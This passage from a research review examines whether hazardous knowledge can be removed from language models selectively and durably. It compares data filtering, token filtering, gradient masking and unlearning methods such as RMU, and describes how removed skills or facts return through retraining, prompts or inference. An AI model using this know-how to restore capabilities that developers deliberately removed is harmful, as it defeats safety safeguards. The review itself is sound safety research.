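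*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) studies a game in which the right answers are known exactly. Each board has four records, and each record adds a weight to one of five slots. The basic skill is to work out the total in each slot. The advanced skill is to predict what kind of board will come next, which depends only on the total in slot 1 and on what happened on earlier boards.

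Tsiokos trained small networks on the prediction task alone, then tested whether simple classifiers, called probes, could read the five totals from the networks' internal activity. The probes could read the total for slot 1 in 97–98% of cases, but the totals for the other slots in only 5–10%. The networks had learned the part of the basic skill they needed and very little of the rest.

Such a network would score poorly on the basic skill if tested on all five totals, but it could still do the advanced task. A developer who tests a model on the precursors of a hazardous skill could therefore wrongly conclude that the model lacks the skill, because an expert's idea of a prerequisite may include much more than the model uses.

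Learning the advanced skill can even damage the basic one. Tsiokos took a network that computed every total exactly and trained it further on prediction. A single update introduced errors unless Tsiokos prevented the prediction task from changing the part of the network that computed the totals. All these networks are tiny, and Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way.

### Hard problems solved and easy ones failed

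If models relied on the same prerequisites as people, a model that could solve hard problems would rarely fail easy ones. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. It used questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science and editing text, each rated by how difficult people would expect it to be.

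The models made more mistakes on questions that people find harder, so the order of difficulty for people partly predicted the order for the models. But the models also failed very easy questions. For example, a model that could add 50-digit numbers might get 3,913 plus 92 wrong. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty and did not clearly improve on easy ones.

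Those models are now old, but the mismatch has persisted in some newer ones. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested 17 kinds of visual task, such as counting the regions in a picture. Three people averaged 96.1%, while GPT-5.5 scored 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that people failed in all three attempts. In *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), 83.4% of people found the word "loll" in a word game, but models missed it 98.3% of the time.

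A few strange failures don't prove much, because a model can slip on a question it is able to answer. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, reduced this problem by using the results of thousands of models on six sets of questions. They assumed that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty δ correctly with probability

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

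and estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fitted the results. One model's slip makes almost no difference to such an estimate.

The estimated difficulties correlated only weakly with most human measures, such as school grade or expert ratings. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in one set of mathematics problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with difficulty at 0.49 in another set but at −0.08 in the first. Zhou and colleagues found closer agreement, perhaps because they checked their ratings against people's expectations, whereas some of these measures poorly reflect what people find hard.

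Kordi and colleagues also trained models on questions from one level of difficulty and tested them on the others. The training helped most at neighbouring levels and sometimes made the models worse at distant ones. If solving hard questions required everything needed for easy ones, training on the hard ones should have helped at every level.

There is some evidence on the other side. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) reports that probes can predict human difficulty ratings from a model's internal activity more easily than ratings based on models' performance. So a model may represent roughly which problems people find hard, even when its own mistakes follow a different pattern. This doesn't show that the model needs the easy skills to solve the hard problems.

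*Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* gives the most direct comparison with human prerequisites, covering eight models, 18,066 students and 4,118 mathematics questions. When students answered a question correctly, they had also answered all its prerequisite questions correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 48.16% for the best model. This standard is strict, because a question had 16 prerequisites on average and one wrong answer among them is enough to fail it.

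Comparing the average share of prerequisites answered correctly with overall accuracy is more informative. The two figures would be roughly equal if answering a question correctly were unrelated to answering its prerequisites correctly, and if the prerequisites were about as hard as other questions.

| Learner | All questions correct | Prerequisites correct, given a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
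| Mistral 7B | 21.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3 80B | 92.5% | 93.9% |
| Students | 79.6% | 93.6% |

A correct answer is good evidence that a student has the prerequisites, but almost no evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 has them. Qwen3 80B is also only slightly more likely to have the prerequisites when it answers correctly than when it doesn't, though the largest possible difference was smaller for that model.

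The comparison may be biased in the students' favor, because their records cover only questions they attempted, presumably in roughly the order their school taught them. Another limitation is that a language model assigned the concepts to the questions, and a check of 400 questions found that it was right 79.3% of the time. However, the gap between students and the best model was about as large on the questions that passed this check.

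The models did not share an order with each other either. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 means the stronger model can answer everything the weaker one can. A prerequisite map that fits one model may therefore not fit another.

A map of prerequisites drawn from students is still useful as a list of dependences to test in a model. But a model that fails the basics may still have the hazardous skill, and removing the basics may not remove it. This is true even of a logical prerequisite, such as converting masses to find a reaction's yield. A model may be able to do the conversion only as part of the yield calculation, or it may have memorised the answer.

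### Skills that share weights

Removing one skill can damage another even when neither depends on the other. Michaud and colleagues demonstrated this with networks trained on two families of parity tasks that shared no digits. They deleted the units that mattered least to one family, hoping to remove the ability to do the other. In many networks, a little more training brought some of that ability back.

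The overlap between the families varied with the random numbers used to start training, and in some networks deleting units separated them cleanly. The tasks were the same each time, so the overlap was partly due to chance. The researchers could also reduce it by training the network further on the family they wanted to keep, with a penalty that pushed unneeded units towards zero. After that, they couldn't recover the other family, however few units they deleted.

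Skills in a real language model were no easier to locate. Michaud and colleagues tried to shrink Llama 3.2 1B while preserving its ability to predict Python code. After some retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. However, they ranked the parts with a simple method, and a better one might find more structure.

*Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) tested whether overlap makes removal more damaging. Earlier researchers had varied the data or the unlearning method, which made it hard to isolate the effect of the model. Wybitul and colleagues kept the data and methods the same and varied the model.

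They trained six models, each with 254 million weights, on English Wikipedia. The forget domain was biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text. The adjacent domain was medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science, and the retain domain was all other subjects. They separated biology from the rest with selective gradient masking, which directs what a model learns from chosen texts into a small reserved group of weights. They used it for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training.

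Three measures of the models' internal activity confirmed that more masking produced more separation. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the models formed two groups of three, one more entangled and one more separated. The adjacent domain also moved away from biology, but only about two-thirds as far as the retain domain.

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) makes the model worse at predicting biology text while training it on the retain domain. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) also trains the model on the retain domain, but pushes all its weights away from their original values. RMU disrupts the model's internal activity when it processes biology text. For a fair comparison, they measured the damage at the same level of forgetting, when the model's error on biology text had risen by 0.4.

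| Method | Reduction in retain damage in the most separated models | Result for adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times less | About 4 times less |
| WDR | About 1.3 times less | Slightly less, with overlapping margins of error |
| RMU | About 4 times less | No clear difference |

The results for WDR are weak because the margins of error overlapped for the retain domain too. Under RMU, the damage was small to begin with, so a fourfold reduction is a small absolute improvement, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as the separated group. Adjacent subjects, which are closest to biology, were the hardest to protect, and none of the methods trained on them to prevent damage.

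Wybitul and colleagues conclude that entanglement is one cause of collateral damage, but acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. Their training method may also have changed other properties of the models, such as where knowledge is stored. Masking gathers biology knowledge into a few weights, which might make it easier to remove even if the overlap stayed the same. They also trained only one model at each level of masking. The consistent ordering under WGA makes it unlikely that chance explains the whole effect, but more models would help to show how large the effect is.

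The experiment still gives good reason not to treat collateral damage as proof of a shared prerequisite. All six models learned from the same articles, but removing the same amount of biology did about four times as much damage in some as in others. If the damage came only from other subjects depending on biology, the training method should have made little difference.

### Which connected facts survive

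Overlap does not always make knowledge harder to remove. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (Shah, Hu and Le, 2025) studied facts about Harry Potter and about US senators in four models with between 2.7 billion and 13 billion weights. It measured entanglement in the source texts rather than inside the models, using how often people, places and events appeared together. A question scored higher if it named more things closely connected to the main characters or senators.

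Before unlearning, the models answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. Shah and colleagues tried two unlearning methods. One trained the models to replace the facts with generic text, which weakened the correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. The other directly lowered the probability of the original text and was meant to preserve the models' other answers. It reversed the correlation, to between −0.14 and −0.25, in every combination of model and subject, so the models now answered questions about well-connected facts correctly less often than questions about other facts.

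The researchers suggest that this method repeatedly changes the weights that well-connected facts share, so it damages those facts most. To test whether the link was causal, they reworded questions to name more or fewer connected things while asking for the same fact. Naming more of them raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69% after the replacement method, but lowered it from 13% to 4% after the direct method.

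The rewording gives the model an extra clue when it names a particular law instead of writing "the legislation". That clue could explain the improvement after the replacement method. The direct method may have taught the models to avoid answering whenever several familiar names appear together.

When Shah and colleagues reworded high-scoring questions to name fewer connected things, the share of correct answers after the direct method rose from 37% to 62%. The models must still have contained many of the facts they had failed to give, which counts against the researchers' view that this method is closer to genuine erasure.

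## How selective removal has been in experiments

A developer who keeps hazardous facts out of the training data doesn't have to worry that they are still hidden in the weights, so data filtering should give cleaner removals than unlearning. Several teams have trained models from scratch to measure how clean these removals are. The drop in score in the forget domain has to be compared with the drops in neighbouring subjects and everywhere else, because a filter that discarded nearly all text would also produce a low score in the forget domain.

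### Filtering out dual-use biology

For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights, when other openly described experiments of this kind stayed below two billion. They had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. Their stronger filter discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of the training data and 9.36% in a smaller, more specialised part used last in training. In a weaker version, a classifier picked out harmless documents to keep from the last part, so the filter discarded only 4.96% of it.

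The researchers measured the removal with the biology questions in WMDP, the multiple-choice test of knowledge close to the hazardous material. They first revised the test to make guessing harder, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% and they had trained their unfiltered model only until it reached about 50%. One revised version dropped every question that three other models could guess from the answer options alone, which left 868. Another, with 1,076 questions, never showed the model the options together, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to each. The filtered models scored at about chance on this version. When the test showed the options together, they still did worse than the unfiltered model, but the removal was less complete. Some of the difference between the two formats may come from general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which no biology filter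 would remove.

The filter seems to have done little harm to the model's other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues saw no drop in unrelated abilities, such as common sense and reading comprehension, and at most minor damage to knowledge of school and college biology. But they left virology and medical genetics out of these tests because both overlap heavily with WMDP. A medical student would probably notice a loss in those two subjects first, and the experiment can't rule one out.

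The filter also discarded a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. The stronger filter did not use the classifier.

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether the filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. They had a language model write 1,000 questions about the abstracts of biology papers. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. This is a serious gap in the protection, since anyone who can find a paper can paste it in. A company that keeps its weights private could also use this ability to give only trusted users the missing material, through a database.

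The models lacked the facts but could still work with them when given the abstract, which looks encouraging for selectivity. However, the researchers wanted questions that a non-expert holding the abstract would find trivial, so good answers show that the models could still read. They are much weaker evidence that the models kept the background a person would need to follow a harder paper.

The team also tried to replace the missing knowledge with false knowledge. They had a language model rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then added the results to the last part of the training data. This often raised the filtered models' WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that text resembling biology, even when it was wrong, helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. If so, WMDP partly measures familiarity with how biologists write, which a developer would have no reason to remove.

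### A smaller reduction at Anthropic

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and the other on an equal amount of unfiltered data. At what they call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on the WMDP benchmark from 33.7% to 30.8%.

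Filtering lowered the model's score from 33.7% to 30.8%, which the researchers describe as a 33% reduction. Guessing scores 25%, so the score fell from 8.7 points above chance to 5.8. The filtered model still had two-thirds of the measurable knowledge, and the unfiltered model had little.

None of the harmless abilities tested dropped significantly, including chemistry and biology, which are closest to the removed material. However, the removal was modest, which makes this result easier to get. With stricter settings, chemistry and biology declined most, as sceptics of selective removal would expect.

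The team chose which documents to remove using a small language model fine-tuned to recognise harmful text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model working from written instructions, was slightly better at sorting a test set of AI-written documents. But when the researchers added it to the filter as a second step, the WMDP score of the model trained on the filtered data rose slightly instead of falling. They suggest that real documents differ from the AI-written ones, and that harm is too nuanced to specify in a simple prompt.

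### Taking out medicine and keeping biology

Filtering training data by whole documents is crude. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English documents, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in them. To keep French out this way, its developers would have had to discard every document that contained a French phrase. Rathi and Radford, who tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, instead filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. A token filter can remove a single sentence about food poisoning from an article about growing vegetables in water and leave the rest.

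The experiment tested two ways of filtering medical tokens. In one, the model could read the tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them, which removed far more of the medical skill. An ordinary model could match the largest model trained with blanks, which had 1.8 billion weights, on medical text using a seven-thousandth of the computing power. Document filtering had a smaller effect, with an ordinary model needing about a thirtieth of the computing power. The effects of both blanking tokens and filtering documents grew with model size.

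Token filtering was also more selective. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of both filters, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens, and trained a model with 521 million weights at each setting. They measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives less probability to the words that actually come next. At any given loss on medical text, models trained with token filtering had a lower loss on biology text than models trained with document filtering.

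After token filtering, the largest models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the American medical licensing exam. Biology scores fell slightly, and scores in other sciences and the humanities did not fall. When the researchers asked common health questions without answer options, the filtered models were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered one, and one reply wrongly described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria".

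These results depend on where the researchers drew the line between medicine and biology. Their medical test included anatomy, virology and medical genetics, which a university might teach in a biology department. A developer who wanted to keep those subjects would have lost much more useful knowledge.

Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" because their classifier identifies text about medicine, which is not always the text that makes a model better at medicine. A passage on statistics might help a model read clinical trials even if it contains no medical words. The classifier also mislabelled about 11% of tokens when identifying text about medicine, and the filter quickly became less effective when the researchers deliberately added more errors. Removing more tokens made up for a poor classifier but made the models worse at everything else.

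### A second test of the same boundary

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the medicine experiment with models of up to about one billion weights and added a method of their own. They removed the documents that were most medical, which made up a fifth of the training tokens. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. They compared this method with document filtering, token filtering and the unlearning method RMU, which they applied to a model trained on the filtered documents.

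The table shows how much each method raised the loss on correct exam answers in the paper's largest model, compared with no filtering. The last column, which is not in the paper, divides the medical figure by the biology figure.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Medicine ÷ biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 2.9 |
| Token filtering | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 3.0 |
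| Document filtering, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 4.2 |
| Suppression during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 6.9 |

The damage to biology here was more than slight. Under token filtering, biology lost a third as much as medicine. These results probably differ from Rathi and Radford's exam results partly because the exams were scored by counting correct answers. A model can give the right option much less probability than before and still choose it, so damage can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. Glarou and Jaggi preferred the loss because small models often score near chance, where accuracy is not very informative.

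By the measure in the last column, token filtering was barely more selective than document filtering. This is weak evidence against Rathi and Radford, because biology loss need not rise in proportion to medical loss. They compared the two methods at equal medical loss, which is fairer.

Suppression during training did best, and its advantage grew with model size. The ratio was 3.9 in the smallest model (113 million weights) and 6.9 in the largest, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting for the largest. They suggest that small models need more training before they represent medicine separately enough for it to be suppressed alone. If larger models form that separation earlier, it may be easier to suppress one subject without affecting closely related ones in the models that matter most.

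### What neighbouring subjects teach each other

A developer who worries that chemistry articles contain some biology can remove the chemistry articles from the training data too. Shilov and colleagues measured what models lose as a result by training small ones on English Wikipedia, filtered by Wikipedia's own topic labels. A narrow filter removed only the articles labelled biology, while a broad filter also removed those labelled medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment.

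The broad filter removed more of the model's biology knowledge than the narrow one did, so the neighbouring articles must have been teaching some biology. It also did much more damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science, as expected, because the model had read no articles on them. The narrow filter made the model worse at those subjects too, even though the model had read every article about them. Biology articles therefore teach a model some medicine and chemistry, and vice versa, so a developer cannot filter out one subject without losing some knowledge of the others.

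Both filters slightly improved the model on more distant subjects, such as history and geography. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so the filtered ones trained more on these subjects.

Shilov and colleagues hoped to do better with selective gradient masking, the training method that Wybitul's team later used to vary entanglement. It leaves all the articles in the training data and controls which weights they can change:

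1. Before training, the developer reserves a small part of each layer for the forget domain. Here it was one of 32 attention heads, which relate words in a text to each other, and 64 of 4,096 other units.
2. When the model trains on an article labelled biology, only the reserved weights change.
3. On a random tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights are off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them.
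4. On all remaining articles, the whole network trains normally.
5. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The final model was worse at biology than either filtered model. In the neighbouring subjects, it did worse than the narrowly filtered model but better than the broadly filtered one. It was therefore more selective than the broadly filtered model on both counts. It also lost a little general knowledge, equivalent to training with about 5% less computing power.

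The method works because it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology passage inside a chemistry article mostly changes those weights too. The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the language to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it, about 144 million tokens. After the researchers zeroed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of that amount.

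This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, which is encouraging, but even the largest model was tiny. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, which they warn may not reflect how a model performs on real tasks. They also warn that their forget domain probably made up more of the training text than real hazardous material would.

### Unlearning after training

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) fine-tunes an existing model, which takes less compute than training a large model again. The team that built the WMDP benchmark introduced RMU to lower models' scores on that benchmark. The developer picks a random direction in the space of the model's internal activations and fine-tunes the model so that text from the domain to be forgotten pushes its activations in that direction. Later layers then receive something close to noise. A second part of the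 training keeps the activations on ordinary text close to what they were.

That second part directly protects only the kind of text the developer uses for it. In their comparison, Rathi and Radford used medical papers as the text to forget and old books from Project Gutenberg as the text to keep, so the training did not directly protect biology.

The damage is easy to miss, because the usual check is MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, few of which are close to any hazard. Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026), in *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, looked closer to the hazard. They had GPT-5.2 write 100 safe, expert-level questions near the biology part of WMDP and another 100 near the computer-security part. Then they tested RMU and four other unlearning methods on two models. These are the biology results for RMU:

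| Test | Zephyr-7B before | After | Llama-3-8B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.9% | 31.7% | 69.1% | 25.0% |
| Safe questions nearby | 98% | 47% | 100% | 26% |
| High-school and college biology | 72.0% | 69.2% | 74.7% | 37.9% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.7% | 57.6% | 60.1% | 40.2% |

RMU removed about half of Zephyr-7B's safe expert knowledge in areas closely related to the hazard, although MMLU showed almost no damage and school and college biology questions showed little. On Llama-3-8B, RMU removed the hazardous knowledge more thoroughly but did heavy damage everywhere.

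The other methods did not remove hazardous knowledge selectively either. Across both models, the highest score on the safe biology questions after unlearning was 67%, and the method that achieved it left the WMDP score at 45.6%. In computer security, one method kept 77% on the safe questions but lowered the hazardous score by only eight points.

A hundred questions are enough to detect losses this large, but they may not all test knowledge worth keeping. GPT-5.2 wrote them from categories it had found in WMDP itself, so some may test nearly the same facts as WMDP does, in safer words, and losing those facts would be part of the removal. A human expert checked the security questions but not the biology ones.

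RMU's effects are also less durable than those of filtering. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Shilov and colleagues, further training on the missing subject restored the knowledge much sooner after RMU than after token filtering or selective masking. This fits Barez and colleagues' argument that such unlearning mostly hides a capability.

### Mathematics, programming and languages

Most unlearning research deals with facts rather than skills. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, tried to remove either grade-school mathematics or Python programming from four models with 2 billion to 70 billion weights. On most tasks, their best method lowered performance by more than 80% on the target skill and by less than 10% on other skills and general knowledge.

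The method finds the region of internal activity that, say, mathematics questions produce. Whenever the activity from a question falls in that region, it stops the model and tells the user that the query is not valid. The weights don't change, so this is refusal with an unusually good detector. These would be the best results of any method if the skill had been removed. As it is, they show that a model's activity on mathematics differs clearly from its activity on programming, but they don't show whether anyone could remove one ability and keep the other.

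Their other method changes the model's activity as it runs, shifting individual units towards the values they have when the model uses the skill to be kept. It removed less of the unwanted skill and did slightly more damage to the one being kept. In tests on languages, it removed English, Spanish or Hindi fairly cleanly, but removing German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic also hurt at least one other language. This looks like entanglement, since understanding Vietnamese doesn't require knowing German.

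Li, Sun and Weng tried an older method that deletes the units most important to a skill. It could remove mathematics while keeping programming, but when they tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense even with only 0.01% of its units deleted. A teacher would expect programming to be the easier skill to remove, because many programming exercises need arithmetic but school arithmetic doesn't require Python. The nonsensical output suggests that the deletion broke the model generally, so the result is poor evidence about which skill depends on which. The researchers say that removing one skill while keeping another that depends heavily on it needs finer analysis than theirs.

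### Separating the harmful uses of a concept

Several projects in 2026 tried to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (2026) provides test material for this, with 2,583 harmful items covering 68 dual-use concepts, most often in computer security. Each harmful item has a benign partner about the same concept, so a method that removes the whole concept will fail on the benign partners.

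*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* uses these pairs. Its method records a model's internal activity on the benign questions, finds the main directions of that activity, and confines all changes to the remaining directions. In Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, and it still answered every benign one. Its accuracy on WMDP's security questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so the model refused more harmful requests but kept almost all of the knowledge tested. In Granite-4.2-3B, the WMDP score fell further, from 38.4% to 28.1%, but MMLU also fell, from 52.4% to 32.3%. The paper reports that general knowledge dropped in every case where the hazardous score dropped a lot. The figure for benign questions is consistent with this because it counts every answer that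 isn't a refusal, even if the answer is wrong.

*Mark, Don't Erase* keeps the hazardous knowledge and makes its use depend on a marker, so it is best compared with other ways of making a model refuse. On a model with 14 billion weights, ordinary refusal training lowered WMDP biology accuracy from 79.2% to 1.9%, but also made the model refuse 97 of 166 harmless virology questions. With the marker, WMDP accuracy fell to 17.9% and the model refused 33 of the virology questions. It averaged 74.2% on the harmless tests, compared with 79.7% before training and 72.7% for RMU.

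The researchers also varied how many of the hazardous answers in the marked training data were correct. The more hazardous knowledge a model retained, the better it distinguished hazardous questions from harmless ones. The correlation was moderate, at 0.54 over 24 training runs, but it suggests that erasing knowledge of a hazard makes a model worse at recognising it. The researchers acknowledge that the method offers no protection once someone else has the weights.

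### Whole subjects are not single skills

Medicine, biology and Spanish are whole subjects, whereas a developer worried about a hazardous skill has to remove a single skill whose prerequisites are also used in legitimate work. The experiments therefore show that a developer can remove a large body of knowledge and keep most related knowledge, but not that a developer can remove the last step of a procedure and keep all the steps before it.

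A whole subject is easier to filter than a single hazardous skill because it has its own vocabulary, journals and textbooks. A hazardous skill may combine ordinary knowledge in an unusual way, with few documents about it alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. Most of these experiments targeted whole subjects, so they tested the easier case.

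A successful removal is also hard to interpret. When Rathi and Radford removed medicine, they removed anatomy and medical terms along with diagnosis. If their model is slow to learn diagnosis afterwards, that may be because it has lost the prerequisites, as the impossibility argument predicts. The biothreat questions in *Deep Ignorance* come closer to the real case, because they cover specialised knowledge more advanced than general biology, and school biology survived. But the filter discarded a large amount of specialist text, and nobody tested whether the model kept the knowledge between school biology and the biothreat material.

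A better experiment, which none of these teams has done, would use a harmless skill with known prerequisites. Researchers could train one model on a complete school chemistry course, and another on the same course with all yield calculations removed but every lesson on balancing equations and converting masses kept. They could then test each prerequisite separately and check whether the second model can calculate yields anyway.

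The table compares what the experiments measured. Percentages are test accuracy unless marked otherwise. The studies used different tests, so the rows give only a rough ranking.

| Method and model size | Proxy | Removal | Nearby loss | Distant loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, 6.9 billion (O'Brien and colleagues) | Dual-use biology | To about chance without answer options, less complete with them | Minor in school and college biology; virology left out | None observed |
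| Document filtering, "medium" (Chen and colleagues) | Weapons-related science | 33.7% to 30.8%, with chance at 25% | No significant drop in chemistry and biology | No significant drop |
| Token filtering, 1.8 billion (Rathi and Radford) | Medicine | To about chance on medical exams | Slight in biology | None observed |
| Suppression during training, 1 billion (Glarou and Jaggi) | Medicine | Loss up 4.09 | Biology loss up 0.59 | Loss up 0.16 |
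| Selective gradient masking, 254 million (Shilov and colleagues) | Biology | More than narrow or broad filtering | Between narrow and broad filtering | Like training with 5% less computing power |
| RMU, Zephyr-7B (Diamant and colleagues) | Dual-use biology | 65.9% to 31.7% | 98% to 47% on safe questions | 58.7% to 57.6% |
| RMU, Llama-3-8B (Diamant and colleagues) | Dual-use biology | 69.1% to 25.0% | 100% to 26% on safe questions | 60.1% to 40.2% |
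| Blocking by internal activity, 2 to 70 billion (Li and colleagues) | School mathematics or Python | Down more than 80% on most tasks, by refusal | Other skill down less than 10% | Down less than 10% |
| Changes confined to unused directions, Granite-4.2-3B (*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*) | Computer security | 38.4% to 28.1% | Benign requests still answered, correctness unknown | 52.4% to 32.3% |
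| Marking, 14 billion (*Mark, Don't Erase*) | Dual-use biology | 79.2% to 17.9%, by refusal | 33 of 166 virology questions refused | 79.7% to 74.2%, including biology and virology |

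## How easily a removed skill comes back

A model that scores at chance on a test may need only a few training steps to pass it, or many new documents. The reacquisition cost, *c*(*M*) in the impossibility argument, is what a model needs to gain a missing skill. Premise 3 is that *c*(*M*) is low for any model that has all the prerequisites. A skill removed alone is always in the outer fringe, one step away, but knowledge space theory doesn't measure the size of that step.

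A model can regain a skill by working it out from what it still knows, by using information from a prompt or a search, or by further training. The effort required is measured in attempts for the first route, pages of text for the second, and training tokens for the third. Customers of a company that keeps its weights private can usually use the first two routes, while anyone who has downloaded a model can also retrain it. Removal keeps a skill from a particular person only if every route open to that person requires more than they can provide.

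### Describing a tiger to a model that has forgotten tigers

Shumailov and colleagues divide knowledge into axioms, which are the smallest units, and theorems, which a model can derive from the axioms. Their example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger. An animal that is big and striped and gallops is a zebra.

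Suppose a developer removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, and ears, eyes and tails to recognise cats, so it keeps every concept that defines a tiger. A user can describe a big, striped cat, give it any name and ask questions about it. Shumailov and colleagues call reintroducing the concept this way "ununlearning", and it works just as well on a model that never read about tigers. To prevent it, the developer would have to remove "striped", and the model could then no longer recognise zebras. They conclude that developers must also filter what users ask and what the model answers.

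The example makes premise 3 true by definition, because a tiger is nothing more than its features put together. It also relies on a user who already knows what a tiger is. Someone who had never heard of tigers would have to find the right combination of features. With six features, they could try all 64 combinations, but 30 features have more than a billion.

### Facts that follow from other facts

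Family relationships are almost as easy to recover as the tiger. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of a fictitious woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model can lose this fact and still know that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. By the researchers' definition, a method "deeply" unlearns a fact *k* if

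*k* ∉ Ω(*K* \ *U*, *R*),

where *K* is the set of facts the model knew, *U* is the set of facts the method removed, *R* is a list of rules such as "a husband's child is also the wife's", and Ω is everything that follows from the remaining facts by those rules. The developer has to break every route to *k*, as with a skill that has alternative prerequisites.

Wu and colleagues trained four models on 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people. They then used four unlearning methods to try to remove 55 of the relationships, one at a time. Deeply unlearning a single fact could require removing more than ten. They measured how much of a smallest set of facts sufficient for deep unlearning each method removed (recall) and how many of the other facts the model kept (accuracy). No method reached 80% on both. The best result came from gradient ascent, which trains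 the model to give the target fact a lower probability. With this method, one model kept 77% of the other facts at a recall of at least 80%. It kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, which were closest to the target.

Even a recall of 80% doesn't guarantee protection, because the remaining facts may still leave a route to the removed fact. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues count a fact as recoverable whenever it follows from the rules, without checking that the model can draw the inference. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) has a strong language model try to infer the removed fact from related facts that the unlearned model still gives. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) removes the smallest set of facts that blocks every route verified to work. This should spare some harmless facts, since the developer can ignore routes that follow from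 the rules but don't work in practice.

### When the last step is hard to find

All these deductions are short. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested longer ones in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, using 20 textbook algorithms such as Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. One algorithm at a time, they trained three models of 4 billion to 12 billion weights to stop revealing it. They then gave the models programming problems whose time limits required the missing algorithm or one about as fast. The models could run code and received comments on failed attempts, and each had 128 tries per algorithm.

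Without hints, every model failed to recover the same nine of the 20 algorithms. One of the nine was Moore's voting algorithm, which finds the item that makes up more than half of a list. The program stores one candidate and a count. It adds one to the count when the next item matches the candidate, subtracts one when it doesn't, and switches to a new candidate when the count reaches zero. A beginner could follow this, but the models didn't find it in 384 tries. With a step-by-step explanation in the prompt, the two models that reason at length before answering succeeded in 100% and 87.5% of tries.

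So a model can have every prerequisite of a skill and still fail to take the last step, even when that step is easy to explain. Extra feedback from a stronger model raised one model's average success rate from 20.5% to 36.6%, but the model recovered no more algorithms than before. An explanation wasn't always enough either. After reading the steps of Hierholzer's algorithm, which finds a route that crosses every link of a network exactly once, the two reasoning models succeeded in only 5% and 13% of tries.

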